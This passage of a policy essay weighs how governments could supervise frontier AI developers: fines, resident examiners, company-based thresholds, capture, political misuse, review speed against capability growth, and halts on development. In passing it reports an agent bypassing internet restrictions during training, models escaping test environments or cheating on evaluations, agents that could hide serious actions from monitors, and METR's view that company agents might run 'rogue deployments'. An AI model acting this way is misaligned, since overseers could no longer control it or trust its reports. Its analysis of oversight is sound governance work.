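SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines are negligible compared with a gain of €500 million, so these laws must depend mostly on embarrassment, lawsuits and the honesty of the people who write the reports.

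Regulators can also increase $p$ by adding independent checks, such as a protected whistleblower and an official who reads the company's logs. If two such checks each had a 60% chance of finding a hidden result, the chance that at least one would find it would be $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%, which is just enough in the first example. If both relied on the same incident report, the second would add almost nothing.

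Heavier fines could also give a company more reason to skip the test, unless someone with access can ask why it wasn't run.

### Wills's argument for supervision

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise the companies that build the most capable models. He defends the idea at greater length in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. His argument runs roughly like this:

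1. Frontier AI could do immense harm and immense good, so a regulator should neither ignore it nor stifle it.
2. Officials cannot yet write good detailed rules, because the technology changes quickly and many of the gravest risks are speculative.
3. Officials who can gather information, and who have discretion over what to do with it, can learn first and respond in proportion later.
4. Governments already supervise industries in which companies have more expertise than the state, including nuclear power, aviation and medicines.
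5. No other kind of regulation could both reduce the risks and preserve the benefits, and the stakes justify the dangers of giving officials so much discretion.

Parliaments would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, then ask for more information where something worried them, sit in on internal meetings and look at how the company used its own models. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious dangers, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence.

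This licence is less demanding than the FDA's because a developer would only have to let the supervisors in and follow their orders, not prove that its model was safe.

The second premise has held up well in one respect. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both needed rethinking or had gaps within months, even though the people who wrote them knew a good deal about AI. But some risks look less speculative than when Wills wrote. Lawmakers could now write a fixed rule requiring every developer to report any model that escapes a test environment, without needing a supervisor's judgement.

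The fourth premise gives less support than it seems to, because bank supervisors have sometimes missed unfamiliar risks, and many dangers from frontier AI are unfamiliar.

Most of the disagreement should be about the fifth premise. Audits, reporting duties and liability might together work nearly as well with less discretion. This autumn provided some evidence against that, because the Commission had compulsory incident reports and a right to ask questions but still learned of some incidents from the press. A team that saw each developer's incident log would probably have learned of them earlier. But the AI Office had held its powers for only three months, and a better reporting form might fix part of the problem.

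### A permanent team for each developer

Officials with these powers could visit once a year or assign a team to each company year-round. Annual visits would probably miss even more at an AI developer than at a bank, because the developer can change its agents' permissions in an afternoon. Some of the most worrying uses of a model, such as having it help train its successor, also happen inside the company, with no release date to prompt an inspection.

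Much of the routine work could be light. A team might receive a weekly count of alerts, the share of agent activity that went unmonitored and a list of new checkpoints in use. It would then examine one subject in depth, for example by repeating a surprising safety test. The team could work mostly from its own offices, as British bank supervisors do, whereas the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. It would test model weights at the company's premises, so that it never had to hold a copy that somebody could steal. This would partly answer Wills's worry that supervisors could become a target for hackers.

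Such close supervision is affordable because there are so few companies. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning 20 people to each of five AI developers would take 100 people. At $500,000 per person per year, which is high for a government but low for an AI company, they would cost $50 million a year. Recruiting 100 qualified people may be harder than finding the money. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some of them.

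### Which companies to supervise

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covered developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think a law should define its scope by characteristics of the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

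One reason they give is that the computing power used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. Another is that the total is hard to define. Lawyers could argue over whether to count a training run that failed and restarted, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. They also argue that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for those capabilities.

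Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the security system. If the law covers the company rather than individual models, nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. The developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using, including models it never plans to release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger that could apply to anything from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. They do not propose a supervisor or favor any level of oversight, so their proposal is compatible with Wills's. It would also improve his, since he suggests computing power only as a natural starting point.

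A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that any attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from smaller developers. If many companies could build a model that helped make biological weapons, supervising the largest ones would not be enough.

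A high threshold also partly answers the objection that supervision would entrench the biggest companies. Fixed costs weigh more on smaller firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 0.1% of a $20 billion one. Start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest for companies just above it, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders, so a law should phase in the duties. Supervisors could also entrench the leaders by treating the leaders' methods as the standard, even if a newcomer had found a safer method.

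### Discretion and capture

Wills acknowledges that supervisors might make arbitrary or biased decisions, and that companies may not know in advance how to comply. Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret, so outsiders would have trouble noticing either problem.

European law limits the Commission's discretion without removing it. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give the company access to the file. In an emergency it can act first, and even keep a model off the market, but only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the law and a risk of serious damage. A supervisor could work under similar rules and publish its findings after a delay, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

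Regulatory capture would be harder to prevent than it is in banking. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so supervisors would deal with the same people constantly, and rotation and cooling-off periods would work less well.

Having more than one regulator may be a better protection. A developer that had won over a federal agency would still face the Commission and California, as long as federal law let California keep its own audits and incident reports. This is a strong argument for Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The industry objects to the cost. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and covers AI laws of every kind. Letting a few states audit a few frontier developers would cost far less.

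Wills also warns that a supervisor's mission may grow until it neglects the worst risks. The AI Office already has to divide its attention. In its first round it pursued more than 30 companies over their training data while asking the leading developers about safety. Both tasks are legitimate, but an agency of 100 people could easily spend most of its time on training data, which is more familiar.

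### Political misuse

A supervisor that could delay a release could also punish a company the government disliked. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched the listing to investors. Curi writes that the administration's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the warning.

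The evidence is ambiguous about whether the FTC had good reasons. Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents, the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and its spokesperson said people at other companies had received demands to testify. But even if the FTC's reasons were good, the episode shows how much damage an official could do by choosing when to ask a question, and delaying a major release could do far more damage.

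Political pressure can also make a regulator too lenient. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with the industry's leadership than with regulating it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An official in that position might be lenient with a company the White House regards as a national asset.

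The usual reply is to make the agency independent, but Congress may not be able to guarantee its independence since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the president's power to dismiss the FTC's leaders. This is probably the most serious objection to an American supervisor, and Wills does not fully answer it.

Congress could reduce the danger by giving the supervisor broad powers to obtain information and much narrower powers to stop a company. Requiring the supervisor to ask every developer above the threshold the same routine questions would make it harder to single one out. Congress could also require a court's approval for anything longer than a brief emergency delay. The American AI Security Act includes another useful protection, which lets a developer release a model if the government doesn't finish its review on time, so officials could not block a company by never reaching a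 decision.

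## Whether review can keep up with AI development

The American AI Security Act would give officials 60 days to review a model. If they needed longer, the developer could release the model before they had finished. Whether 60 days is enough depends on how long a good review takes and how much the models change in the meantime.

### Review times and doubling times

METR measures progress by task length. It works out how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put the original doubling time of this length at about seven months. The more recent figure is four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the length doubles every $d$ months, then over $t$ months it grows by a factor of

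$$2^{t/d}.$$

| Interval | Time | Growth if $d = 4$ | Growth if $d = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| FDA standard review | 10 months | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Quarterly report | 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One METR task-length evaluation | 1–2 weeks | under 1.1 | under 1.1 |

The FDA aims to review a standard new drug application within ten months of accepting it. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If OpenAI kept up that pace, a ten-month review of GPT-6 Astra that started with its rollout would end around when OpenAI released the fourth model after it.

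A regulator can also choose how often to review a developer by deciding how much growth to allow between reviews. If the doubling time is four months, it would have to review the developer every $4\log_2 1.5 \approx 2.3$ months, or about every ten weeks, to keep that growth below 50%.

### What task length leaves out

How dangerous a model is depends partly on the length of the tasks it can complete, but also on what it tends to do, what its developer gives it access to and who is using it. Being able to handle programming jobs eight times as long therefore doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous. A small improvement that lets a model finish the last difficult step of a cyberattack might add more risk than a large one that only makes it better at routine software.

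The measurements are also poor at the top of the range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set METR was then using. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, so the uncertainty about one model was larger than a year's progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describes capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

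Figures from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four numbers gives a half-the-time task length of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is nowhere near 16 hours, but it still implies a doubling about every five months. (The fit is crude, and by October the staff may have been giving their agents different work.)

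Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at a stricter standard of 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

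These are good reasons to doubt the most dramatic forecasts. They do less to justify relying on annual audits, because even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it more than triples between audits. A model that is mediocre at an employee's work can also still do damage. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were older than the ones Hong tested.

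Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for these estimates.

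### Staff and money

METR had about 35 employees at the last published count and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, whereas its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three main workstreams. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says that METR is now short of people rather than money.

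Public figures for the government bodies are older and hard to compare. In 2025 the EU AI Office had a staff of more than 125, who also had to administer the rest of the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute put its funding at about £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. All three may have grown since.

Developers operate on a much larger scale than outside evaluators such as METR. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October. At that rate, 250 working days would come to $600,000, more than the highest salary METR advertised. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, which would be nearly $6 million a year, more than METR had sought for a whole workstream. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, but an outside evaluator may not. Median use also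 rose 62% in one month, so a public agency that fixed its computing budget a year ahead would soon find it too small.

Developers give METR free access to their models, which covers part of this cost but also means that METR gets some of what it needs from the companies it assesses.

Governments have trouble hiring quickly even when they can pay. A specialist who will handle secret results on weapons usually needs a security clearance, which can take months. Outside evaluators need good security because they hold material that others want. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained anything sensitive. It then spent more on security, which a very small evaluator might not be able to afford.

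Companies can also hire an agency's best people once it has trained them. There are so few experts that the same people turn up in companies, government and outside research groups. Paul Christiano founded the research centre from which METR grew, later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and now sits on OpenAI's board. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Nothing suggests that either has behaved improperly, and people who change jobs bring useful knowledge. But a regulator that excluded everyone with connections like these would have few experts left to hire.

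### Continuous review

If a regulator audits once a year, its latest findings are on average at least six months old. A permanent on-site team avoids most of that delay. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers now have close to the access of an Anthropic employee, and Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank inspectors.

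Analysis can still be slow when reviewers work on site. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying only how much AI was speeding up research there. If one such team assessed five developers in turn, each developer would wait 55 weeks between assessments, slightly longer than under an annual audit. Assessing all five at once would take 20 people, more than half of METR's last published staff count.

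The researchers could not easily have gone faster. METR changed its view of what might hold back progress several times during the work, and at the end it still had no confidence in its conclusion on that point. An official who had to report after two weeks would have reported one of the earlier views.

Even routine tests take longer than they should. A task-length evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but METR allows at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. By August, METR still had not published results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

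Continuous review works best for changes that are easy to recognise, such as an agent gaining new permissions or someone switching off a monitor. Making a fresh judgement on every new model would require many more reviewers.

### Reviews after a jump or an incident

A regulator with few staff could save its full reviews for moments when something important has changed. The difficulty is in choosing the trigger.

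Officials could order a review whenever a new model's measured task length is at least double its predecessor's. If both measurements were as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 (treating 5 to 66 hours as a 95% interval) and their errors were unrelated, a new model exactly as capable as its predecessor would trigger a review about 23% of the time, and one whose task length had really doubled would go unreviewed half the time. The true error rates are probably lower, because METR gives every model the same tasks, which should cancel some of the error. They would still be high for a legal threshold.

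Estimates from a company's own staff are no more reliable. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

An incident is a clearer signal, but it comes after something has already gone wrong, and even the companies do not always notice.

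Officials could instead ask questions whenever the company makes a decision it must know about, such as starting an unusually large training run, giving agents access to a new internal system, or letting a model help train its successor. OpenAI argues that developers should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and some of those could also serve as triggers. But the developer usually decides how to measure them. If a review began when agents could complete half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI would be close to the threshold, at 46%, and would also be the one estimating how long each task takes.

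### AI tools for supervisors

Tarullo doubts that bank supervision can reliably catch unfamiliar dangers, but he thinks AI may be the "best bet" for fixing it. He adds that AI may become essential to supervision, since banks increasingly use it to manage their risks.

In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, Michael Hsu, acting Comptroller of the Currency until early 2025, describes how AI might speed up bank supervision. AI agents would shorten examinations and monitor particular practices at a bank between visits. Examiners could build their own tools in days rather than waiting years for an IT department. Hsu wants experienced examiners to teach these systems how the agency works in practice, including which data to distrust. He also wants "trust engineers" to guard against invented facts, mistaken actions and cyberattacks.

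AI tools could greatly reduce the work of review. If a developer's log holds a million actions, 100 of them serious, one person checking 100 actions a day would need 40 years to read everything. A tool that catches 90% of the serious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave about 10,100 to check, or 20 weeks' work. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the checking would take about two weeks. Either way, the tool would miss ten serious actions, and these might be the ten that a clever model had hidden most carefully.

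AI tools are much less help in deciding what to look for. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Examiners could therefore delegate checklist work to AI, but would still have to decide for themselves what else to investigate. That might still be worthwhile, since Tarullo complains that checklists leave examiners no time to follow their hunches.

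Supervisors who use AI to examine AI developers would face a conflict of interest that bank supervisors mostly avoid. Hsu asked Claude and Gemini to help analyse which supervisory tasks AI could take over, which is harmless when the subject is banks. An official who used Claude to examine Anthropic would depend on the company for the tool, and on the model for full and accurate information about itself and its maker. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people knowing, so it would be unwise to assume that the same models would always report one.

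The official could use a rival company's model instead, although models with similar training may share blind spots. An agency could also run an openly available model on its own computers, where no developer could alter it or cut it off. Such a model would probably be weaker than the ones it monitored. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers work on how detection depends on the relative strength of the two models. If METR can show that this relationship is stable, an agency could estimate how much weaker its own model can safely be.

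### Making development wait

Governments or companies could slow down development instead of speeding up review. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, which gives an idea of what a halt involves.

According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in its extra safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It had evidently restarted much of this work by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

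Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These cases show that a frontier developer can stop at short notice and survive. But in each case the company decided when to halt, what the halt covered and when the danger had passed. No regulator announced conditions for restarting. The halts were also short compared with the time careful review takes. Two weeks is less than a fifth of the time METR's assessment at Anthropic took. Some of the halts stopped safety testing along with everything else, so a regulator that ordered a halt would need to exempt the tests whose results it was waiting for.

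Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known case for a slower pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

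Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and he has seen no plan that would make this likely to go well.

The most important opponent of a slowdown is the American president, Donald Trump, who said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. His position has some merit, because a company can delay a risky model without every competitor stopping work on safe ones. But it assumes that each company will recognise when its own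 model is risky, and will be willing to wait while its rivals carry on.

Naam's evidence also counts against a general slowdown. If AI's usefulness in real research is growing slowly, a slowdown would delay valuable products to prevent an acceleration that may not come. The strength of this objection depends on data that only the developers hold. Anthropic defended its redactions by arguing that the missing evidence could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but redactions sincerely meant to slow the race can also keep the public from learning how fast AI is advancing.

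A pacing rule would also have the measurement problem. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed, so someone would have to judge when a model had reached that level, using measurements as noisy as METR's.

A fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce. A law could, for example, require developers to give evaluators the finished model at least 20 working days before release, which is the minimum in the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by less than 20% in that time. The developer could keep working on its next model during the wait, so it would lose some sales but little research time. Because the rule would delay only the release, it would not restrict internal use unless a second waiting period applied before staff could connect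 a new model to the company's own systems.

### Which borrowed tools go out of date

Approving a whole model is the form of review least suited to a product that changes every month or two. The FDA can spend ten months reviewing a drug because the molecule doesn't change during the review. If a regulator spent ten months reviewing GPT-6 Astra, many customers would have stopped using the model by the time the review ended. Annual validation has the same weakness, but if a review found a faulty method, such as a careless way of marking tests, the finding would still apply to later models that used that method.

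An expert committee's vote on one model would also soon be out of date. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic four weeks after the EU panel met about escaped models, which is fast for a public body. That delay did no harm because the questions were not about one version's test results.

How quickly a regulator can backtest a forecast depends on how often the predicted event happens. The Basel test needs a year of trading days. At its autumn pace, OpenAI would release about five models in that time. But a heavily used model could produce enough alerts in a day for a regulator to check the developer's forecast of its incident rate. For rare disasters, a model version may be retired long before there is enough data to test the forecast.

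Re-analysis can keep up fairly well, because a developer can freeze a checkpoint and keep the transcripts. Once an agency has written software to re-score one set of test results, it can run the same checks on the next model with little extra work, until models score near the maximum and the test needs replacing. Building a replacement is slower. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and in that time the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 2.4-fold if it doubled every four months.

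Resident examiners probably lose the least when models change quickly. Much of what they learn is about the company rather than the model, such as whether managers listen to objections, how long staff take to answer an alert, and which teams get exceptions to the rules. These habits can outlast several models. An examiner could also carry a list of unresolved findings from one release to the next. Examiners' technical knowledge would go out of date much faster, so an agency would have to give them time to keep learning.
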